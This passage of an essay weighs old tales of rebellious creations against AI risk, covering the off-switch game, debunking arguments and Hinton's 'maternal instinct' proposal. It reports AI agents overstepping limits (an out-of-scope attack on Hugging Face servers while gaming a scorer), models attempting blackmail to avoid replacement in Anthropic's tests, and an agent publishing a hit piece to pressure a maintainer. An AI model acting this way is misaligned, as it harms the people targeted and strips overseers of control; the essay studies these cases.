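This scenario resembles *R.U.R.* without the massacre, since nobody in the play plans to replace humanity either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that a gradual loss of control has no single agent and no single defining event, which makes it hard to stage. It is also hard to describe this kind of displacement as an escape, because every AI system in the scenario might do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of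 control.

None of this is a measurement. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour's share of American output had stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through electrification and the computer. If displacement were well under way, a fall in that share would be one of the first signs to look for. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Their argument depends heavily on AI competing that broadly.

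Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the only thing that acts. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow things down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict instead, possibly before the technology arrives, because people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by leading customers to withdraw their money, and fear of AI could change politics in a similar way.

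The criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They mention strikes, boycotts and regulation, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. But Jedlička is right that they give resistance few chances to succeed. He doesn't show that it would succeed, but he claims only that more futures are possible than they allow. Butler's *Erewhon* already describes one, in which people see the danger in time and destroy their machines.

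### Is there any retaliation?

Frankenstein's creature kills Victor's bride because Victor has broken his promise. The AI tests that seem closest to this instead measure how models respond to obstacles to their goals. Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment in 2025, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of the report. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do serious harm when they had enough autonomy and met such obstacles. Some tried blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death.

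In the blackmail experiments, the model had a chance to prevent something that was about to happen, such as its own replacement. A threat made beforehand is meant to prevent the replacement, while revenge would come afterwards, when it could no longer gain the model anything. To test for retaliation, researchers would have to make the replacement final, leave the model with the damaging information, and see whether the model still used it. Shelley's creature threatens Victor to get a companion and later, when it can no longer get one, kills his bride in revenge.

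A model can behave like this without fearing death, because being switched off will usually prevent it from reaching whatever goal it has. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no case of this misalignment in real use, by its own models or anyone else's. That was before the incidents of 2026, but those don't look like revenge either. The July agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, says that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

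The closest real case to retaliation is a small, odd dispute over software. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a minor improvement to matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), a software blogger, the agent replied with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

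The agent attacked the person who had rejected its code, so the case looks more like retaliation than Anthropic's tests do. But Shambaugh had not made the agent, and if he is right about its purpose, the post was meant to get the code accepted and not only to punish him. It is also unclear how much the agent did alone. Its operator, who came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment" and has apologised. According to The Decoder, he says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, but his word is the only evidence for this.

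### The erased letter as a calculation

The rabbi of Chelm could stop his servant because it bent down when he told it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of whether a machine would also let a person stop it. Russell, a co-author, drew on this work for his robot that waits for its owner's decision.

As in Russell's example, the robot can act on its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait for its owner to decide. Switching off is worth 0. The plan is worth some amount *U* to the owner, but the robot does not know what *U* is.

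Without her help, the robot can do no better than act if the plan is good on average and otherwise switch itself off. This is worth

max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If it waits, and she never makes a mistake, she stops every bad plan and lets every good one through. Waiting is then worth

E[max(*U*, 0)].

The second amount is never smaller than the first. It is larger whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan would help or harm her, because the robot then learns something from her decision.

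For example, suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it waits, she stops only the bad plans, which raises the average to 8.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whatever the plan. She then lets a good plan through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

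8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This falls below 4 when *e* exceeds one third. A robot that cared only about her welfare would then do better to ignore her.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for an off switch if the bad outcome is the larger one, as it is here. Under their formula, the person with the off switch would have to stop about 37 per cent of the good plans and allow about 26 per cent of the bad ones before the robot did better alone. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

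If the robot is sure what the plan is worth to her, it learns nothing from her decision, and it does best to wait only if she never makes a mistake. This is uncomfortable because developers want their systems to learn what people want, and a system becomes more certain as it learns. In the Chelm story, the letter moved out of reach as the servant grew. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game has less reason to wait for her decision as it becomes more confident.

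Later work generalizes the result but makes it less reassuring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a person of limited rationality who has to communicate what she wants. They confirm that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine and the human each see only part of the situation, which gives the machine new reasons to disable the switch. For example, a robot that detects a gas leak its owner hasn't noticed might expect her to stop it from breaking a window, and be right that stopping it would be a mistake.

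The game's biggest assumption is that the robot already wants what the human wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't resemble that robot. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, so they had a fair idea of what OpenAI's staff would have said, but they went ahead without asking. More uncertainty about people's wishes would not have helped, because the agents were not acting on those wishes. The game shows that a machine with the right aim could have a reason to accept an off switch, but developers would still have to train it to have that aim.

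### Where the stories break down

A golem has one maker, or a few who work together, but AI systems rarely do. The AI agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on software called OpenClaw, and its operator rotated between several AI models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Other people had built the software and the models, and none of them had met Shambaugh. In the July incident, OpenAI trained the models and launched the agents, but other people had written a test that included impossible tasks. Chin and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether control was lost without asking who lost it, and at what level. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, though it had neither made the agents nor asked for them.

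AI systems also have no single moment of coming to life. Victor Frankenstein sees his creature's yellow eye open, and the rabbi writes a word to animate the golem. A developer trains a model in stages, tests it, changes it and perhaps releases it, while each agent starts when someone gives it a task. A developer who waited for a moment of animation before taking precautions would act too late. The main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during a test. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted it, roughly as the rabbi stops the golem by rubbing out a letter. This did not affect GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack and was already in public use.

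A larger difference is that AI systems can be copied. Victor Frankenstein worried that one pair of creatures might have descendants, but a company can start thousands of agents from one model in a day. In July, one agent that was running short of its computing budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then directed hundreds of others. The creatures in the stories mostly fight for their own lives or companions, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. Stopping one agent would have made little difference to the project.

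The maker in a magic tale can go back over his words to find what went wrong. But nobody specified the July agents' behaviour, and their instructions already ruled out the methods they used, so better wording might not have changed much. The cause probably lies in training, though METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and some people suspect that models also pick up bad behaviour from fiction about rebellious machines.

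A creation also needs no malice or soul to escape its maker's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. When one agent found the message board, its chain of thought read "OH MY GOD!" A model trained on human writing can produce such a line whether or not it feels anything, and the account of the attack is the same either way. Readers who imagine someone behind the words are doing much what Helena does in *R.U.R.* when she looks for a soul behind the robots' fits.

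## Does it count for or against the fear of AI that the story is old?

The age of the story counts for very little either way. Some writers dismiss the fear of AI as an ancient myth with new characters, while others treat the myth as a warning from people who had learned something. Both sides need to show how the old tales relate to what machines do, and the age of the tales doesn't show this.

### The debunking argument

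A debunking argument gives people a reason to discount a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Suppose a woman believes that a bridge is about to collapse only because she dreamed it. Dreams don't depend on the state of bridges, so she should drop the belief once she remembers where she got it. But she shouldn't conclude that the bridge is sound, because the dream is no evidence of that either. And if an engineer has shown her a crack in the bridge, she has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on the dream.

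Andreessen uses an argument of this kind in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He goes through it quickly, but it has roughly four steps:

1. The fear that a technology will rise up and destroy the people who made it is an ancient myth, which runs from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the Terminator films.
2. This myth is "deeply coded into our culture", and it is why people now fear that AI will kill them.
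3. A fear with this cause is a poor guide to the truth, because the myth stirs up emotion and leaves out the benefits of new technology.
4. People should therefore set the fear aside and "apply rationality instead".

He also calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, and evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival as it has shaped animals. He complains, too, that nobody has said what evidence would prove the fear wrong. These arguments are about machines, and their strength does not depend on the Prometheus myth.

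Andreessen also argues from history that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, he called the fear of AI "hysterical" and compared it with the hysterias of other eras, including the Salem witch trials. But if people panic about every important technology, a panic can't help anyone tell which ones are harmful. Andreessen partly accepts this, since he grants that a panic may contain a legitimate concern and that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes.

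In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever predicted such an outcome correctly. If so, he asks, where are those people in Pessimists Archive, the collection of old panics that Andreessen cites? A collection of only false alarms can't show how often alarms are false.

### Asimov's complaint and its descendants

Before Andreessen, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov also diagnosed the fear instead of answering it. He was tired of stories in which a robot turns on its maker, and he called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as they put handles on knives and insulation on wires. The safeguards he imagined were his three laws of robotics. A robot must not harm a person or let one come to harm, it must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it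 must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

The word "complex" suggests a fear that needs treatment more than an answer. But Asimov treated the fear more fairly in *Little Lost Robot* (1947). A research station has a few robots with a weakened first law, and when an angry worker tells one of them to get lost, it hides among 62 others that look just like it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy them all. A colleague says she is showing a Frankenstein complex, but she turns out to be right about the danger, because the robot later tries to attack her. The story illustrates how the label lets her colleague avoid the question of what the weakened law might lead to, though as fiction it can't show that such fears are sensible in real life.

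Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, notice another oddity in Asimov's position: his laws imply that robots without them would be dangerous. They make the debunking argument in its plainest form, holding that there is "no real menace by robots" and that the fear comes from cultural history and religion, so nobody needs to teach the laws to a robot. However, they add that military robots and drones do kill people, and they consider banning any robot that breaks the first law. They therefore dismiss the threat of a robot that goes mad on its own but take seriously the threat of one that does what its owner wants.

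In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) makes the milder charge that "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape human control, warps public debate. He grants that superintelligence is possible, but argues that fearing it distracts people from machines that are already everywhere and have no judgement. His main example is GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition program that sorts every picture into one of 1,000 categories. It is very accurate with the right kind of picture, but it can't detect the wrong kind, so it gives an absurd answer with high confidence.

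Falk recommends replacing Shelley's creature with Talus, the iron servant in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* (1590–96). Talus obeys the knight Artegall completely and thrashes lawbreakers without mercy. Artegall grows lazy and lets Talus carry out brutal punishments that Artegall would never inflict himself. It is a good story about delegation, and it is closer than *Frankenstein* to the story of the servant who ruins his master by serving him.

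But a fear can be correct even if it distracts people from other dangers. If Falk is right that people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about bad software, he would be right even if the worry had come from a textbook instead of a novel. His case depends on how large the two dangers are and whether attention to one reduces attention to the other. He measures the fear's hold on the public by the box-office success of Marvel's superhero films, which shows only what people pay to watch. Software has also changed since he wrote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had faults of judgement, but they were not limited to 1,000 categories.

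The best-known statement of the religious version of the charge comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argues that popular books on robotics and AI repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and look forward to a perfect one, where they will live in new bodies. In the AI version, machine intelligence transforms the world, and people get new bodies by copying their minds into computers.

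Andreessen says something similar about people who fear AI. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. He concludes that the "AI risk cult" has all the characteristics of an apocalypse cult. This may describe how some of these people behave, but a group that behaves like a cult can still be right about a danger.

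### Does the myth cause the fear?

Andreessen chose a bad example for his first premise, since nothing in the Prometheus myth rebels against its maker. The golem of Chelm would have been a better one, although nobody has shown that every culture has stories of this kind. A more serious problem is that the present fear is newer than these stories. Falk thinks Shelley's creature was new in two ways, because it came out of modern science and because its intelligence made it impossible to control. If Falk is right, the fear of a machine that outwits people is only about two centuries old.

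Its age would not matter much anyway. People have been afraid of plague for thousands of years, with good reason.

The second premise, that the myth causes the fear, is much harder to test. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) infers that our expectations about AI are "fundamentally shaped by fiction" from the history of the singularity, an idea people credit partly to the novelists Stanisław Lem and Isaac Asimov. But in the same passage she traces the hypothesis behind it to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned that an ultra-intelligent machine could design still more intelligent ones. The idea may well have come from both fiction and Good's reasoning. Her better objection to the singularity, which doesn't depend on fiction's influence, is that it relies on computing power continuing to grow, and that this growth has so far followed an economic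 and technical regularity, not a law of nature.

Barthelmess and Furbach reason that if the fear comes from a biblical ban on acting like God, it should be weaker in Japan, where people grow up with Shinto and Buddhism. They cite experiments by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, who compared university staff in Japan and the United States and could not show a difference. Barthelmess and Furbach suggest that the people tested were too highly educated to be typical. That is possible, but it leaves them without evidence for the difference they expected.

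They also propose too many causes for one fear. Besides religion, they mention the memory of the industrial revolution and the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Perhaps all three play a part, but the uncanny valley can't explain much of the fear of a chatbot, which has no face.

Another approach is to examine the reasons people give. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI in 493 episodes between 2018 and 2026. They used AI models to break each guest's case down into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

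The guests reached 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped the chains by the mechanism each relied on. They did not sort them by plot, so they give no count of how many follow *Frankenstein*, but their two leading pessimistic mechanisms allow a rough estimate:

| Mechanism | Chains of reasoning | Nearest form of escape |
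|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people | 14 | Displacement |
| Technology develops faster than people can oversee it | 11 | Runaway |

If both groups count as versions of the old pattern, they make up roughly a quarter of the pessimistic side, though the comparison is loose because one conclusion can rest on several chains. Unlike Shelley's plot, neither needs a creature with a grievance. Wiener also argued for the second from the speed of machines, and a person could reach it by watching committees try to regulate other things.

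Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic guests in pairs and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two settled all the others. About 40 per cent concerned what causes what, 26 per cent what will happen, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, is an optimist about AI, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that countermeasures come after a first failure, and that extinction allows no second attempt. The history of myths about escaped creations would not help much to settle this disagreement.

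None of this disproves the second premise. The guests all come from one podcast, whose host chooses them, and most have thought about AI more than the public has. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasons people express may not be the ones that formed their opinions. Some pessimists may have picked up the fear from films as children and found arguments for it as adults. They would then be like the woman with the dream after she has talked to the engineer, and anyone who wants to reassure them has to address their arguments.

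### Is a fear from stories always a bad guide?

Andreessen weakens his own third premise. He says that the myth's "presumed evolutionary purpose" is to make people consider the risks of new technologies seriously, and he admits that fire can burn down cities. If stories of this kind survived because they helped people avoid real dangers, they would have some connection with the truth. He could answer that they now give far too many false alarms, but a warning that is often wrong is still a reason to check for danger. However, he gives no evidence that the myth ever protected anyone.

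Tracing the fear of AI to the industrial revolution is also an awkward way to debunk it. Barthelmess and Furbach describe how living and working conditions for the working class became dramatically worse as factories spread, and how the Luddites in England destroyed weaving machines and fought the army. If some of today's unease goes back to that, it goes back to harm that people suffered. That harm is relevant to the fear that machines will take people's livelihoods, as the weaving machines did, but not to the fear that machines will rebel.

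The best support for the third premise comes from two writers who are themselves afraid of AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that when he raises the subject of advanced AI, people immediately mention the Terminator or *The Matrix*. They are using fictional evidence, which means treating an invented story as an observed case. Screenwriters choose events that audiences will enjoy, so an event's appearance in a film is almost no evidence of how often such things happen. Yudkowsky thinks a film can mislead even people who know it is invented, because they take it as their starting point and adjust from there, as when someone says that AI won't be quite like the Terminator.

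Nick Bostrom described a related error, which he called good-story bias, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. People who judge what is plausible by what they have seen and read will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without successors. Such an ending may be much more likely than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but few people would want to watch it.

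Both arguments are reasons to distrust the stories, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom concludes that AI is safe. Good-story bias can also make people too calm. Someone used to stories about robot wars may overlook a less dramatic danger, such as people slowly losing their influence over the economy, or may expect a hero to step in.

As for the fourth step, a person who discounts the fear still has to decide what to believe instead. In a 2023 reply to Andreessen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that Andreessen had not engaged with the worry that people may fail to control very capable AI systems. Andreessen had reassured his readers that people build, own and control AI, but Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down.

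This is a good answer to the claim about control and to part of the category-error argument, because a reactor has no wishes and is not alive, yet it can still escape its operators' control. The answer does not show that an AI disaster is likely. Andreessen could also reply that engineers knew what a meltdown was and which readings would warn of one, while he is still waiting for a testable account of the AI equivalent. It is fair to demand such an account, but that demand has nothing to do with how old the fear is.

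### Hopes of salvation are just as old

If an ancient origin discredits the fear of technology, it should also discredit the hope, because people have imagined being saved by technology for as long as they have imagined being destroyed by it. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a substance that would cure disease and prolong life.

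Andreessen makes similar promises. He writes that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and gives the child the machine version of infinite love. He also says that AI will help cure all diseases and take people to the stars, and that if machines ever replaced all human labour, the result would be a material utopia. Jacobs notices that Andreessen describes AI as boundlessly compassionate and then, a few pages later, as only code that can't want anything. Andreessen might say that "compassionate" describes how the tutor will act, not what it feels. But then an AI system could also act dangerously without wanting to, so calling the fear of AI a category error would not rule out the danger.

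Jabberwocking's *Progress is good* quotes Henry Farrell, who calls Andreessen's later manifesto a creed for the "Religion of Progress" and notes that the words "we believe" appear in it at least 113 times. Geraci's account fits this kind of writing better than it fits warnings of disaster, because the writers he studied most closely, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, mainly promised their readers salvation.

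Optimists can object that they have a record to point to. Andreessen says that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and even if that figure is far too high, nobody doubts that living standards have risen. This is a legitimate argument, but it rests on what happened, not on where the hope came from. Those who fear AI may then cite their own record, including what AI agents did in 2026. At that point both sides are arguing about causes and forecasts, as LeCun and Yampolskiy were, rather than about each other's myths.

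Andreessen may have moved towards treating AI utopians and doomers more evenly. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a16z's summary of a podcast episode, reports his view that both groups are too optimistic about the pace of change.

### Do legends store experience?

Wiener is the best-known defender of the opposite view, that old legends deserve attention because they preserve what people have learned. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he connects the moral traps of his generation's new machines with "a great body of human tradition and human legend" about magic.

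Some legends do preserve memories of real events. The Klamath people of Oregon tell of a battle between two spirit chiefs that ended when a mountain fell in on itself. Geologists have established that the mountain where Crater Lake now lies collapsed in an eruption about 7,700 years ago, when people were living in the region. Witnesses saw the collapse, and their descendants passed on the story.

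Whoever first told the story of the golem of Chelm had no experience of artificial servants, so the legend can't be a record in the way the Klamath story is. But its tellers did know about servants and apprentices, and about orders that went wrong because the person who gave them had left something out. A story about a broom that keeps fetching water may preserve that knowledge very well, but the knowledge comes from giving instructions to people, who usually notice when they have fetched enough. A reader who wants to apply the story to AI needs a separate reason to think that a machine will behave more like the broom than like a sensible apprentice.

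Legends also pass on mistaken beliefs. The same villages that told tales of dangerous servants told others about witches who stole milk, and a seventeenth-century listener could not tell from the stories alone which warning was worth keeping. Anyone who treats the golem as a warning today but dismisses the witches is relying on modern knowledge.

### When an analogy is sound

An analogy supports a prediction only if the two things share the feature that produces the outcome. Overloading sinks both a paper boat and a steel ferry because both float by pushing water aside and a heavier load pushes them deeper, so the paper boat is a fair model of an overloaded ferry. The paper boat also goes soft after ten minutes in the water, but that is no reason to expect the same of a ferry, because the boat softens only because it is made of paper. Similar appearance is irrelevant, since a painting of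 a ferry looks more like a ferry than the paper boat does but doesn't help predict whether one will sink.

By this standard, one tale can give both a good analogy and a bad one. Goethe's broom floods the house because it follows its order literally. An AI system that exploits a scoring bug does the same, so the comparison is sound in that respect. But the broom's frightening face plays no part in the flood, so a human face does not make an AI system more likely to get out of control.

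Other comparisons in the debate deserve the same test. Andreessen says that AI won't come alive any more than a toaster will. That is probably true, but a toaster is harmless mainly because it can do only one thing, and an agent with internet access can do many.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison makes his argument easier to remember but doesn't support it, because physics rules out perpetual motion and he still has to show that something equally firm rules out permanent control. According to Koçak and colleagues, he argues that safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, which has never been true of a large program. His argument therefore depends on a single bug being fatal, which LeCun denies.

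Wiener thought it as risky to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one. He was talking about machines that reproduce, though writers who like the golem analogy might want to borrow the remark. In the 1960s many people assumed that only living things could make others in their own image, and thought it almost improper to compare machines with animals in this respect. Wiener answered that a scientist should try out forbidden opinions honestly, and that their rejection "must not be taken for granted at the beginning". He also said that his account of how machines could copy themselves should be neither taken too seriously as a model of biological reproduction nor ignored.

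He had also supported the comparison by describing step by step how one machine could copy another. People who reject the golem as a model of AI without examining it are making the mistake he warned against. But anyone who wants to use it also has to explain, as he did, which feature of the golem a computer shares and how that feature leads to harm.

### A calculation with invented numbers

How much the existence of the old stories should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely people would be to tell them if AI were dangerous than if it were not. The figures below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

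Suppose someone thinks, before considering the stories, that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous in the way they describe. Suppose the chance that people would have told such stories is 90 per cent if the danger is real and 85 per cent if it is not. The second figure is high because storytellers like conflict and would invent rebellious servants even if the danger were not real. The first is slightly higher because the tales may contain some knowledge about giving orders.

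Now imagine 1,000 worlds that match these figures. AI is dangerous in 100 of them, and 90 of those have the stories. It is safe in the other 900, and 765 of those have the stories as well. That makes 855 worlds with stories, and AI is dangerous in 90 of them:

90 / (90 + 765) = 90 / 855 ≈ 0.105.

The stories have raised the probability from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent, so a debunker would be right to say that someone who went from 10 to 40 per cent after reading about golems has made a mistake.

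By the same calculation, debunking the stories would lower the estimate only slightly. If someone proved that people would tell them with the same probability whether AI was dangerous or safe, the estimate would return from 10.5 per cent to 10. It wouldn't fall to zero, because the original 10 per cent came from whatever the person knew about AI, not from the stories.

Even the absence of such stories would be only mildly reassuring. On the same figures, 10 of the dangerous worlds and 135 of the safe ones lack them, so a person in a world without them should put the chance that it is dangerous at 10 / 145, or about 7 per cent.

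Someone who thinks the legends are real evidence might put the probability that people in a safe world would tell such stories at 0.3 instead of 0.85, which raises the result to 90 / (90 + 270), or 25 per cent. They would then have to explain why storytellers in the safe world would so often avoid the subject, since a servant that runs amok makes a good story whether or not anyone ever builds one.

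## Whom do the stories blame, and does that mislead about AI?

Most readers of these stories blame the maker, but they disagree about what he did wrong, and each view suggests a different way to treat AI:

| What went wrong | Usual example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The maker overreached | The *Frankenstein* films | Don't build it |
| The maker neglected what he made | Shelley's novel | Look after it |
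| The maker wanted a slave | *R.U.R.* | Change the relationship |
| An institution failed, not one proud person | *R.U.R.* again | Change who decides, and how |

Any of these stories can mislead people who forget that companies and governments decide what gets built. But people can be responsible for something they can no longer control, so blaming a company doesn't show that it still controls its machines.

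### The maker who went too far

The American Conservative's *What Masters of Horror Can Teach Us About AI* draws the lesson about overreaching from horror films of the early 1930s. In one, a colleague warns Dr Jekyll that there are bounds he should not cross, and Jekyll shouts that there are none. The essay attributes the same attitude to an industry built around a technology its own creators consider immensely risky.

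Not building a dangerous machine is the only remedy that works even if nobody learns to control one. But the essay recommends only humility and "a sense of perspective", which wouldn't help a developer decide which system to cancel. Jekyll also works alone, so the work would end if he stopped.

AI developers don't work alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on the neural networks behind modern AI, is also one of its best-known critics. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) asked Hinton whether he had helped push humanity into danger. Hinton answered that without him things might have been delayed "a week or two", so he doesn't feel very guilty. If his estimate is right, one person's restraint achieves almost nothing, and the remedy needs an agreement that binds everyone. His estimate is less convincing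 as an excuse, because people can be responsible for harm that someone else would otherwise have caused.

### The maker who walked away

Bruno Latour gave the best-known version of the second answer in *Love Your Monsters*, the title essay of a 2011 collection. He argued that Victor Frankenstein's crime was to abandon his creature, not to make it. Latour was writing about the environment rather than AI, and thought many environmentalists reacted to the damage done by technology as Victor reacted to the creature, by recoiling from it and vowing to do less. He wanted people to keep inventing but to look after the results, as parents look after children.

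Latour takes the precautionary principle to mean that whoever starts something is responsible for its unexpected consequences and has to follow them "all the way". Many people take it instead as a reason not to act until they are certain that no harm will follow. An AI developer who accepted Latour's reading would take responsibility for a system's surprising behaviour, and would keep watching and repairing the system after its release.

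Latour's model of a patient maker is God, who he says has never fled in horror from his creation. But in Genesis, God regrets making people and drowns nearly all of them. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, a reply to Latour's essay, Clive Hamilton asks how anyone can be sure that God is still so patient after the twentieth century. He also points out that care cannot fix some consequences. Being relaxed about them "will not resurrect the dead", and carbon dioxide disrupts the climate for millennia.

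Latour could answer that he never asked anyone to be relaxed. But his kind of care comes mostly after the invention, so it suits faults that a developer can still repair and helps little once nobody can stop the system.

### The AI as mother

Latour thinks of people as the parents of their technology, whereas Hinton wants AI to be the parent. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would still care about people after becoming far more intelligent than us. He expects any capable agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, and he thinks attempts to keep such systems submissive will fail because the systems will find ways round them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that the only case he knows of a less intelligent being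 controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

This uses "control" loosely. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't choose its doctor or overrule its mother when she is wrong. If loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, people in Hinton's future have already lost it and are relying on the AI's goodwill. Babies also grow up, whereas one of Hinton's slides described humans realising "their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

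Fei-Fei Li, another AI pioneer and an old friend of Hinton's, objected that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, favored collaboration between people and machines over instilling human values in the machines. Egan reports both objections in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, along with Hinton's admission that he doesn't know how to build the instinct.

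Hinton argues that a mother who could switch off her love for her child would not want to, because she doesn't want the child to die. He therefore expects most caring machines to keep their maternal instinct even if they could remove it, and to protect us from any rogue ones. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it also implies that a machine that had learned a slightly wrong kind of care would want to keep it.

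When asked in November 2025 whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, Hinton said, "Not really." Balogh (2026) quotes this answer in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, because it must first learn to care. The paper's experiments simulate a tiny world where people get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" network can bring the water or continue its own task, which earns it a reward. A "mother" network judges the child's proposals, but only during training.

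The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that lead to less harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to meet a request. Carrying on with its own task hurts nobody yet, but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water now scores 1. If any available action scores at least one half, the child may not choose one that scores below one half.

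A simplified calculation shows why Balogh forbids harmful actions instead of just making them less attractive. Suppose the child multiplied each action's reward by its grade. A harmless action with a reward of 3 and a grade of 1 would count as 3, while a harmful action graded 0.2 would count as a fifth of its reward. The child would choose the harmful action if its reward were more than 15, but a ban would rule it out however large the reward.

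In one set of trials, networks protected this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But Balogh offers no guarantee outside the worlds specified in advance, and no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the ban if it could remove it. Hinton's proposal depends on that choice. He was still making it in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) pointed out that the proposal remained a theory and not a demonstrated solution.

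### The maker who wanted a slave

In "Enslaved Minds", a chapter of *AI Narratives* (2020), Kanta Dihal connects robot rebellions with slavery. In stories such as *R.U.R.*, the owners want workers with human abilities but deny them human standing, so the robots' uprising resembles a slave revolt. If slavery is the cause of the uprising, better safeguards would only make the slavery more secure without fixing what went wrong. Wiener had also noticed the conflict between intelligence and obedience, but he treated it mainly as a problem for the master.

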